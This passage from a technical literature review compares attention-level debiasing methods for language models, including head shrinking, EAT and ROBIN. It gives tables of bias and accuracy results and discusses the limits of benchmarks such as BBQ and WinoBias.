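Shrinking queries and keys together has a large effect on attention because the dot product multiplies them, so a factor of 0.4 on each scales the logits by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the "She repairs engines" example, the attention weights become more even, changing from 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 to 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28. The smaller values also reduce the head's output.

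The table gives the main results for two of the models. Each bias score is the share of answers that were stereotyped or wrong, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Model and test | Original | Training only | Shrinking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, BBQ bias | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, CrowS-Pairs | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
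| Llama 3.2-3B, MMLU accuracy | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 32B, BBQ bias | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 32B, CrowS-Pairs | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 32B, MMLU accuracy | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Shrinking the heads reduced the BBQ score more than training did, and combining the two worked best. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues tested each model on a broad benchmark unrelated to bias, and accuracy rose, which is surprising for a change that only weakens parts of a network. They do not explain why Llama's accuracy on exam questions rose by six points without any training.

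The bias results need caution too. The training examples came from BBQ, so better BBQ scores may partly reflect practice with its format. The paper treats lower CrowS-Pairs scores as better, although a model with no preference would score 0.50. By that standard, shrinking alone made Llama neutral, and the combination pushed it past neutral, towards preferring anti-stereotyped sentences. Qwen would have started with a slight preference for those sentences and ended with a much stronger one.

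### Making all attention sharper or more even

In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) tested an even simpler method, EAT, which multiplies every attention logit in every layer of a trained model by the same number β. Values below 1 make attention more even, and values above 1 make it sharper. They tried values from 0 to 10 and chose the one that gave the fairest results on validation data while losing less than 3% of performance.

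An earlier method trained classifiers to spread their attention widely, on the theory that this stops them from relying too heavily on a few stereotyped words. Zayed and colleagues found that whether attention should be more even or sharper depends on the model and the data. On one set of tweets to be labelled as sexist or not, BERT was fairest with a β of 0.5, which makes attention more even, and RoBERTa was fairest with a β of 4, which makes it much sharper.

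Their explanation is that spreading a model's attention helps if the model focuses on stereotyped words, but exposes it to more bias if it already focuses on neutral ones.

Lu and colleagues' method tends to make attention more even. On CelebA, they considered that an improvement, but the results for RoBERTa suggest that the same effect could make another model less fair.

EAT lowered classification performance by less than 3.5%. Zayed and colleagues also applied it to three sizes of GPT-Neo, a generative model, measuring bias with BOLD and language ability with perplexity on Wikipedia text. They report that EAT improved fairness there too, with minimal loss of performance.

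### Removing gender from what heads pass on

Jahan's pilot study, mentioned earlier, is useful because it applied the same method to BERT-type and generative models. The method, ROBIN, has two steps:

- It ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss on WinoBias sentences responds to small changes in their attention weights, and selects the top 20.
- For each selected head, it compares the outputs for sentences with "he" and "she" swapped, and finds the four directions in which they differ most. When the model runs, ROBIN subtracts the part of the head's output that lies along these directions.

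The bias measure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities a model gives the original pronoun and the swapped one. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text and can be compared only within the same model, before and after the change.

| Model | WinoBias gap | Reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 → 19.14 | 58% | 12.11 → 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 → 2.51 | 77% | 13.56 → 14.48 |
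| GPT-2 | 15.34 → 9.78 | 36% | 71.35 → 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 → 6.95 | 53% | 126.23 → 135.29 |

Each BERT-type model improved more than the generative model of the same size. The sample is small and the starting gaps differ a lot, but the results suggest that an attention-level method can work in both kinds of model, and that results from BERT-type models overstate its effect in generative ones.

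Jahan also compared ROBIN with switching off the selected heads completely. In GPT-2, switching them off narrowed the gap slightly less, to 10.50, and raised perplexity by 35%, compared with 6% for ROBIN. In DistilGPT-2, it narrowed the gap more than ROBIN did, but raised perplexity from 126 to at least 250. The rankings of the heads were nearly the same, so the difference came mainly from how each method changed the heads. A biased head can also be useful to the model, so removing only some of its output does less harm.

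The improvement did not extend to stereotypes in general. StereoSet scores moved slightly further from 50 in BERT and both GPT-2 models. Jahan used the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, so the improvement might be smaller on new sentences. The gap is also a flawed measure, because a model that gave both pronouns a very low probability would have a small gap even if it rated one much more likely than the other.

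### Comparing the methods

The table includes Lu and colleagues' method for comparison. "Head shrinking" is Hossain and colleagues' method.

| Method | What changes | Layers | Group information needed | Bias tests | Tests of language ability or performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Queries and keys (standardisation, absolute values), plus alignment of values | Last | None in training | Fairness gaps in classifiers | Classification accuracy |
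| KLAAD | Model parameters, through a loss that compares attention | Loss uses the last layer | Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences | BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, BOLD | Answerable BBQ questions |
| ATLAS | Attention weights on one person | Three per prompt, mostly in the last third | The two people in each prompt | Ratio of two answers' probabilities | Perplexity of the model's answers |
| Head shrinking | Query, key and value matrices, then training | Unclear | BBQ questions with known answers | BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | MMLU |
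| EAT | All attention logits, by one factor | All | Gender-swapped sentences, to choose the factor | Demographic parity, BOLD | Classification performance, perplexity |
| ROBIN | Part of the output of 20 heads | Any layer with a selected head | Pronoun-swapped sentences | WinoBias, StereoSet | Perplexity |

Lu and colleagues' method needs the least information about groups. Every other method uses words, sentences or questions that identify the bias in advance, either to make the change or to choose its strength. This makes the other methods harder to apply to a bias nobody has listed, but it lets KLAAD, ATLAS and ROBIN target particular differences, which Lu and colleagues' method cannot do.

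No result in the table shows that changing only the last layer is enough to reduce bias in a generative model. KLAAD comes closest, but although its loss compares attention in the last layer, training can also adjust the layers below, and the attention part of the loss contributed little on BBQ. Hossain and colleagues say in one place that their analysis focuses on the final layer and in another that it combines heads from all layers, so their results cannot settle the question either.

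ATLAS gives the clearest evidence about where bias is located, which is across a range of later layers. If GPT-J's last token gets its information about the two people mostly around layer 20, changing attention in layer 28 would come too late to affect much of that information. *I CAN Debias* likewise found the neurons that counteract bias mainly in the deeper layers, not only the last one.

These findings concern models that were already trained. If a developer trained a generator with Lu and colleagues' layer at the top, the lower layers could adapt to it, as they may have done when BERT was trained with the new layer. But because the method's loss doesn't penalise differences between groups, the lower layers could just as easily learn to pass biased information around the changed attention as to remove it.

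The sizes of the improvements can't be compared across methods, even when the benchmark has the same name. Kim and colleagues use BBQ as a three-option test, Adiga and colleagues remove the "unknown" option, and Hossain and colleagues train on some of its questions. For the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B, Kim and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 26%, while Hossain and colleagues' bias score of 0.68 implies about 32%. This difference in starting points is larger than the 3.9 points that Llama gained from KLAAD.

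The tests of language ability vary just as much. A model could still answer ATLAS prompts fluently while getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, or keep its perplexity while losing accuracy on MMLU. ROBIN raised perplexity by 6% to 7% in the two GPT-2 models, compared with 0.34% for ATLAS, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Jahan measured ROBIN's on ordinary text, where any damage to the model's general ability would show.
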